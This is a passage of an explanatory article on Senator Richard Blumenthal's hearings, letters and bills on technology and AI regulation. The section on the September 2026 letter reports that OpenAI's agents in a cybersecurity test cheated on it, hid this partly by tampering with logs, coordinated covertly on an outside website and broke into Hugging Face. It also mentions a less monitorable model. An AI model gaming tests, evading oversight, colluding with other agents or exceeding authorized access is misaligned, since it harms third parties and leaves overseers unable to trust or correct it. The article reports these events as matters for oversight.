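- **Dario Amodei**, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI might within two or three years help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. He recommended securing the supply of advanced chips, testing and auditing new models, and paying for research on how to measure their dangers.
- **Yoshua Bengio**, a Montreal computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, thought that human-level AI could be decades or only a few years away. He wanted governments to limit who could get access to powerful systems and to fund research on defenses.
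- **Stuart Russell**, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that people should have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. He also wanted a mandatory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

When Blumenthal asked about foreign competitors, Russell said he thought people somewhat overstated China's progress, and he described many Chinese systems of the time as weaker copies of American ones. His proposal about break-ins has held up much better than this assessment, which is out of date now that the best downloadable models are Chinese.

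By the third hearing, on September 12, Blumenthal and Hawley had published their legislative framework, which included licensing and an independent oversight body. Blumenthal called it "a blueprint for a path forward" and hoped to present a bill by the end of the year, according to his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023).

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed licensing for advanced models in high-risk uses. He also asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls infrastructure such as power grids, so that people could always slow it down or stop it. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction and that humans would always decide how much power to give a model, but he accepted that some high-risk services might need licenses. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called transparency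 rules and ethics codes half measures, because a company can disclose a harmful practice and continue it. He wanted bans on some uses and a legal duty for companies to prioritize the people who trust them.

Smith and Altman both supported licensing, but neither specified what a regulator would have to find before refusing a license. The hearings did not settle that question, which would have been the hard part of any bill.

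### Journalism, deepfakes and insiders, 2024

In January 2024 the subcommittee held a hearing on AI and journalism. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, said AI companies had built their products with stolen goods and should pay for the articles they trained on. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis argued that copyright law already allowed much of this use, and that new limits could also hurt journalists.

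A hearing in April dealt with election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, described the robocalls that had imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told Democrats not to vote in the state's January primary. Blumenthal had also used an imitated voice to open his first AI hearing, less than a year earlier.

In September 2024, former employees of AI companies testified at a hearing. William Saunders said that while he worked at OpenAI, there were long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies under commercial pressure could not regulate themselves. Both wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers.

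### Friendly witnesses and open doors

Senators received Altman warmly in May 2023, two months after a House committee berated the head of TikTok. Altman had dined with about 60 House members the night before the hearing. After it, Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day" compared with other chief executives. Five of the nine witnesses at the three main hearings worked for companies that sold AI or the chips it runs on. Some developers of free, open models suspected that licensing would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, although Altman told the senators that new rules should spare small companies and researchers. These circumstances, along with the cloned voice, help explain why people called the hearings theater.

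Blumenthal's hearings took place in public, which is the best defense of them. On September 13, 2023, the day after Smith and Dally testified, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held the first of his "AI Insight Forums" behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, write that neither the press nor the public could watch any of the nine forums and that the Senate never released a full record. They argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills. Their case for a public record is stronger than that argument, because Blumenthal held open hearings and his framework has not become law either.

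The hearing record has been useful for holding Altman to his words, because anyone can compare his statements. In 2023 he asked for a licensing agency, but in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be disastrous for the United States to require government approval before companies released powerful models. Witnesses also have a reason to be careful, because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime.

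A promise made at a hearing is not a rule, and senators have few ways to check whether a company has kept it. Senators could not inspect the tests that Altman said OpenAI ran on its models before release. The subcommittee learned of the weaknesses Saunders described only after he had left the company and chose to talk about them.

### How Blumenthal's view of AI risk changed

Blumenthal has compared AI with social media since 2023. That July, he said Congress could not repeat its mistake with social media, "which was to delay and disregard the danger." In September, he said AI would be even harder to contain than social media if "we let this horse get out of the barn."

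His description of the danger has changed more. In May 2023 his "biggest nightmare" was unemployment. By July he was giving as much attention to pandemic viruses and machines out of control as to lost jobs, which he still listed among the worst possibilities. He also spoke of "enormous good" in medicine and climate research. He said the future was "here and now," but his most frightening examples were hypothetical.

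By September 2026, Blumenthal was warning about a break-in by OpenAI's agents. NHPR's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It sounds like science fiction, but it's real." He called it "an imminent present threat to public safety." He had also become more critical of the companies. In 2023 he saw the White House commitments as evidence that safety testing was achievable and would not stifle innovation, but three years later he accused OpenAI of putting performance and profit ahead of public safety.

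### The letter to OpenAI, September 2026

When Democrats lost their Senate majority in January 2025, Blumenthal lost the power to call hearings. He became ranking member of the Veterans' Affairs Committee and of the investigations subcommittee. At a September 2025 hearing chaired by Hawley, parents described how chatbots had harmed their children, and Blumenthal compared the chatbots to cars with defective brakes.

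Blumenthal's most important letter while in the minority concerned Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, had hacked the company. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. They had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, in part by interfering with logs.

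In a September 9 letter to Altman (Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, 2026), Blumenthal made three main allegations, including that the operation had been larger than OpenAI had admitted. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the agents had apparently used the site for weeks to coordinate. He also alleged that OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation by METR and Redwood, another AI safety group, by giving them data from only one week.

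His third allegation concerned OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3. Investigators can often learn what an agent was trying to do by reading its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes as it reasons. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had described Astra as "less monitorable," and that safety researchers feared its design would make a similar investigation harder. He asked why the company had released it only weeks after the break-in became public.

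He put seven questions to Altman and set a deadline of September 24. Among other things he asked for:

- a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization;
- every website the agents had used to coordinate, and an explanation of how the company had missed the posts;
- whether METR and Redwood had seen the complete logs, and if not, why not;
- any safety recommendations that OpenAI's board or management had rejected.

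These were good questions, and only OpenAI could answer most of them. The letter also shows how little information a ranking member has to work with. Its six footnotes cite only material that was already public: METR's investigation, a *New York Times* article, the researchers' website, an online forum and two social media posts. Blumenthal could point out gaps in OpenAI's account but had no company records to fill them.

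OpenAI published a technical report the same day, acknowledging that it had missed several warning signs. The next day Hawley, who chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee, opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland made a separate request. An OpenAI spokesman, Nate Evans, responded that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report," according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). His statement was general, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to Blumenthal's seven questions. In August, OpenAI had replied to a group of House members but had not provided the logs they requested, and Representative Greg Casar's office (2026) published his reply calling the response "insufficient."

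Blumenthal also joined the letter from Hawley's subcommittee, which asked for documents by October 1. Hawley said that Altman declined an invitation to appear at the subcommittee's hearing on September 30, so the senators heard about OpenAI's agents from Painter and other outside experts. Connecticut's current attorney general, William Tong, said the state would join a multistate investigation of OpenAI. Blumenthal's old office could therefore take the company to court over the break-in.

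### The posts he is due to take in 2027

After the Democrats' victory in November 2026, Blumenthal is in line to chair two Senate panels. The Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs called him its incoming chairman in *Blumenthal Statement on House Republicans' Secretive Effort to Cut Veterans Benefits* (2026). A day later, PBS News reported in *Sen. Blumenthal says federal prosecutor attempting to investigate him* (2026) that he was set to chair the investigations subcommittee. He could hold both posts, just as Carl Levin of Michigan chaired the Armed Services Committee and the investigations subcommittee together from 2007 to 2015. Neither appointment is final, because the majority party chooses its chairs through seniority, party rules and internal votes, according to Jenner & Block. Neither post would make him chair of the Judiciary Committee's Privacy subcommittee again.

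The investigations post matters more for technology companies because it comes with subpoena power. In September 2023, Blumenthal subpoenaed the US subsidiary of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund after the fund would not voluntarily hand over documents about its move into American golf. A company can't simply ignore a subpoena as it can a letter, though it can still resist one, and the Senate may then have to go to court.

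Blumenthal's first technology target may be Nvidia, whose chief scientist testified before him in 2023. He said the company would be "front and center" in his inquiry into donors to President Trump's projects (Hagen, 2026, *Amid clash with U.S. attorney, Blumenthal says he won't be 'bullied'*). Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, had complained days earlier that Democrats could not "go around threatening" companies with investigations. As chair, Blumenthal could also demand the records he asked OpenAI for in September.

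## Bills, votes and enacted law on technology and AI

Making a company test a product or pay for the harm it causes requires a law; a subpoena is not enough. Blumenthal has sponsored many technology bills, but few have passed. Two that did are a 2016 ban, which he co-sponsored, on software that evades ticket websites' purchase limits, and a much more important 2018 change to Section 230.

The text of a bill is good evidence of what its sponsors want, since they have to name an agency and set a threshold and a fine, but it is weak evidence of their influence. Senators can introduce bills they know will never get a vote, and when a bill passes, outsiders can rarely tell how much each sponsor contributed.

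### SESTA-FOSTA, 2018

The 2018 law grew out of the same fight over online sex ads as Blumenthal's campaigns against Craigslist and Backpage. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Backpage from a suit by three women who said traffickers had advertised them on the site when they were minors. The next year Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA) to change that, with Blumenthal as the main Democratic sponsor. Congress merged SESTA into a House bill known as FOSTA, which the Senate passed 97–2 in March 2018 and President Trump signed in April.

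The law removed Section 230's protection in limited cases. Trafficking victims can now sue a website that knowingly assists sex trafficking, and states can prosecute the website. State attorneys general can also sue on their residents' behalf, a power Blumenthal lacked when he confronted Craigslist. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison in most cases.

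Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone with that crime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had brought one such case in about three years. Prosecutors were already succeeding with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering, and federal agents had seized Backpage five days before Trump signed the law. The auditors also found that the trade had scattered across many sites, often hosted abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

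Websites reacted to the bill faster than prosecutors did. Craigslist closed its US personal ads within days of the Senate vote, citing the bill. In *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf (2020) surveyed about 100 sex workers who worked online. Nearly three quarters reported less financial stability after the law and the seizure of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey can't separate the law's effects from those of the seizure.

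Courts have since read the law narrowly. In 2022 an appeals court ruled in a suit against Reddit that victims must show that the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking. In 2023 another appeals court upheld the law's new criminal provision but limited it to conduct that amounts to aiding prostitution. Blumenthal got the kind of change to Section 230 that he had called for in 2010, but there is little evidence that it has reduced trafficking.

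### KOSA

Of his bills that haven't become law, KOSA has come closest. Its central provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. According to *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026), platforms would have to prevent and mitigate specified harms to users under 17, including suicide, eating disorders, sexual exploitation, bullying and addictive design. They would also have to give minors the most protective privacy and safety settings by default.

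Suppose a company's own research finds that its recommendations lead 14-year-olds from diet videos to posts promoting anorexia. Under KOSA, that research would help show that the company could foresee the harm, and a regulator could ask what the company had done about it.

The Senate passed KOSA on July 30, 2024, by 91 votes to 3. The sponsors' press release, carried by Publicnow (2024), called it the first major reform of the tech industry since 1998. That claim overlooks the law Blumenthal had helped pass in 2018. The House never voted on the Senate's bill.

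Civil liberties groups had objected from the start that platforms would take down lawful posts about sex, gender or mental health to avoid being sued. Early versions let every state attorney general enforce the duty of care, and opponents feared that some would use it against material for LGBTQ teenagers. Before the 2024 vote, the sponsors tied the duty to design features, such as endless scrolling and recommendations, and left its enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission. Several LGBTQ organizations then dropped their opposition. Leaving enforcement to the commission was a large concession from Blumenthal, who had made his name suing companies as a state attorney general. The version introduced in 2025 also bars the commission from enforcing the duty based on users' viewpoints.

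The changes protect against hostile state officials better than against a hostile president. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said he still feared that KOSA could be used against LGBTQ young people, especially under Trump's Federal Trade Commission, according to his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026). In *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, Liu (2026) reports that David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute argued the bill would let the government define protected speech as dangerous. The bill's focus on design only partly answers his objection, because a recommendation system is a design feature that chooses which posts people see, and a duty to redesign it can become pressure to suppress some of those posts.

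The technology industry is divided over KOSA. A trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon opposes the bill, calling its standards vague and arguing that parents should decide how their children use the internet. OpenAI endorsed it in May 2026 (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

The House passed a rival bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 on June 29, 2026. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on certain harms but has no duty of care. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Blumenthal had called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" a week before the vote. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the House compromise, answered that states could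 still pass stricter laws, including their own duties of care. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the House bill would push websites to check ages with identity documents or face scans. KOSA would probably create a similar incentive, because its duties also depend on which users are minors.

*Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5, 2026. The bill had 75 co-sponsors, well over the 60 votes it needs. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, said he would seek a vote of the full Senate and keep negotiating with the House. The Senate appears not to have held that vote by early December. If the bill is not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and Blumenthal and Blackburn would have to start again.

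### From chatbots to app stores

Three other bills passed the Judiciary Committee but not the full Senate. The GUARD Act, which he wrote with Hawley, would ban AI companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Chatbots would have to tell all users that they are not human. Companies could face criminal charges for knowingly or recklessly offering minors chatbots that engage in sexual conversation or urge them toward suicide or violence. The committee vote was unanimous, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*).

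Civil liberties and privacy groups called the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Blumenthal told the committee that lobbyists would cite the First Amendment, but he did not say why they would be wrong.

Blumenthal and Lindsey Graham introduced the EARN IT Act, which would let people sue websites over child sexual abuse material despite Section 230. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions of it in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Critics warned that it would discourage companies from encrypting messages. The Open App Markets Act, which the committee passed 20–2 in 2022, would require Apple and Google to allow rival app stores on phones. Blumenthal had pursued a similar goal against Microsoft as Connecticut attorney general.

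Two AI bills with Hawley have made less progress. In December 2023, Cruz blocked an attempt to pass their bill that would deny AI companies Section 230 protection. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, introduced in July 2025, would let people sue companies that train AI on their work or data without consent. It does not appear to have left committee.

### The 2023 framework

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 was a short outline that the senators never turned into a single bill. It had five parts, which Senator Richard Blumenthal's office summarized at the time:

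- **Licensing.** Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would need a license from an independent oversight body. They would have to test models before release and report incidents, and the body could audit them.
- **Liability.** The oversight body and private individuals could take companies to court over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. Section 230 would not protect AI companies.
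- **Export limits.** The government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose their models' training data and limitations, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI.
- **Consumers and children.** People would have control over how AI systems used their personal data, and companies would face strict limits on AI products for children.

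The main objection was that licensing would protect the largest companies. Microsoft can pay for lawyers, audits and months of testing, while a start-up might run out of money waiting for approval. Open models are even harder to license, because anyone can download and alter them. Their developers cannot monitor every copy, and a regulator that withdrew a license could not recall copies already in use.

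Blumenthal answered that he wanted regulation that "permits and encourages innovation and new businesses," but the framework did not explicitly exempt small companies. Still, requiring licenses only for sophisticated and high-risk models would have spared most small developers. He and Hawley were probably willing to slow some open releases, since in June 2023 they had written to Meta criticizing how it released its LLaMA model, which had soon leaked online.

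### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Two years later, on September 29, 2025, the senators introduced a narrower plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would exceed that threshold in about 29 days.

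Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a developer with better methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by passing a law, which is no easier than amending the act.

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, when the secretary asked, hand over what the program needed. That could include:

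- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with which someone else could run a copy;
- the interface or other software that puts the model to use;
- detailed information about its design and training.

Testers would attack each system as skilled criminals or spies might and estimate how likely it was to deceive its operators, escape their control or help an adversary build weapons. The developer would get a report on the risks.

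Developers would have to comply before releasing a covered system, selling it or giving outsiders access to it, including by posting it for free download. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum. The bill has no grace period. Read literally, it would bar deployment from the day it became law, up to 90 days before the testing program had to exist.

The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described it as keeping a model off the market until it met such criteria. A developer complies by taking part in the testing and supplying information. The bill would not stop a developer from releasing a model even if testers found that it could help terrorists build a weapon.

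This is the biggest difference from the 2023 plan, under which an oversight body could have refused a license. The bill also puts a cabinet secretary, who answers to the president, in charge of the testing, and it leaves out private lawsuits and export limits. It postpones the question of licensing by giving the secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements based on the test results. The program would also develop options, including nationalization, for use if AI far beyond human ability seemed likely. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

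Supporters value the bill mainly for the information it would give the government. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it as a serious attempt at accountability, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, called the bill a great first step with two gaps. Developers would not have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally, and the secretary's plan would not have to address development abroad.

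The first gap would have mattered in the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. The bar on deployment would not have covered that test. If the agents' models were above the threshold, the secretary could have asked OpenAI about them, but the bill would not have required the company to report the break-in without being asked.

Opponents have mostly argued against AI regulation in general. When the senators introduced the bill, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* noted the White House's warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. The bill is also open to more specific objections. It sets no limit on the secretary's requests, so an unfriendly or slow department could hold up a release by asking for more material. Collecting several companies' model weights in one place would create a valuable target for spies.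 The bill also lists "a significant erosion" of healthy labor markets among the incidents to test for, which it is hard to see how a laboratory could measure.

### The September 2026 letter and the next Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal cited the attacks by AI agents when they asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in the letter, which Solender obtained. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before recessing until after the election. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation." Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

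Other senators also failed to advance AI legislation. According to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, a power missing from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but would also override state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month. A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as Belmore (2026) recounts in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

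State AI laws are likely to remain a point of disagreement. In July 2025, Blumenthal joined the 99–1 Senate vote to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

The evaluation program's chances improve only slightly in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Senator Hickenlooper's office wrote in a November letter (2026) that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. If all of them and Hawley backed the bill, it would have 57 votes, three short of the 60 most bills need. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of the House and, if every senator voted, 67 votes in the Senate. KOSA has a better chance because it already has 75 co-sponsors.

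Blumenthal also faces competing AI proposals from within his party. The Senate sent his bill to the Commerce Committee, which he left in 2023. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, has published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider a select committee on AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but it also quotes Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, who doubts that Congress will "bite the hand that feeds it."

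The program might do better inside a larger bill. Senator Blackburn's 2026 draft, *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, very probably includes it, since one part has the same headings as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for the definitions, the penalties and the evaluation program itself. The draft also has parts on children's online safety and the GUARD Act. But it would repeal Section 230 entirely, which would bring the program new opponents.
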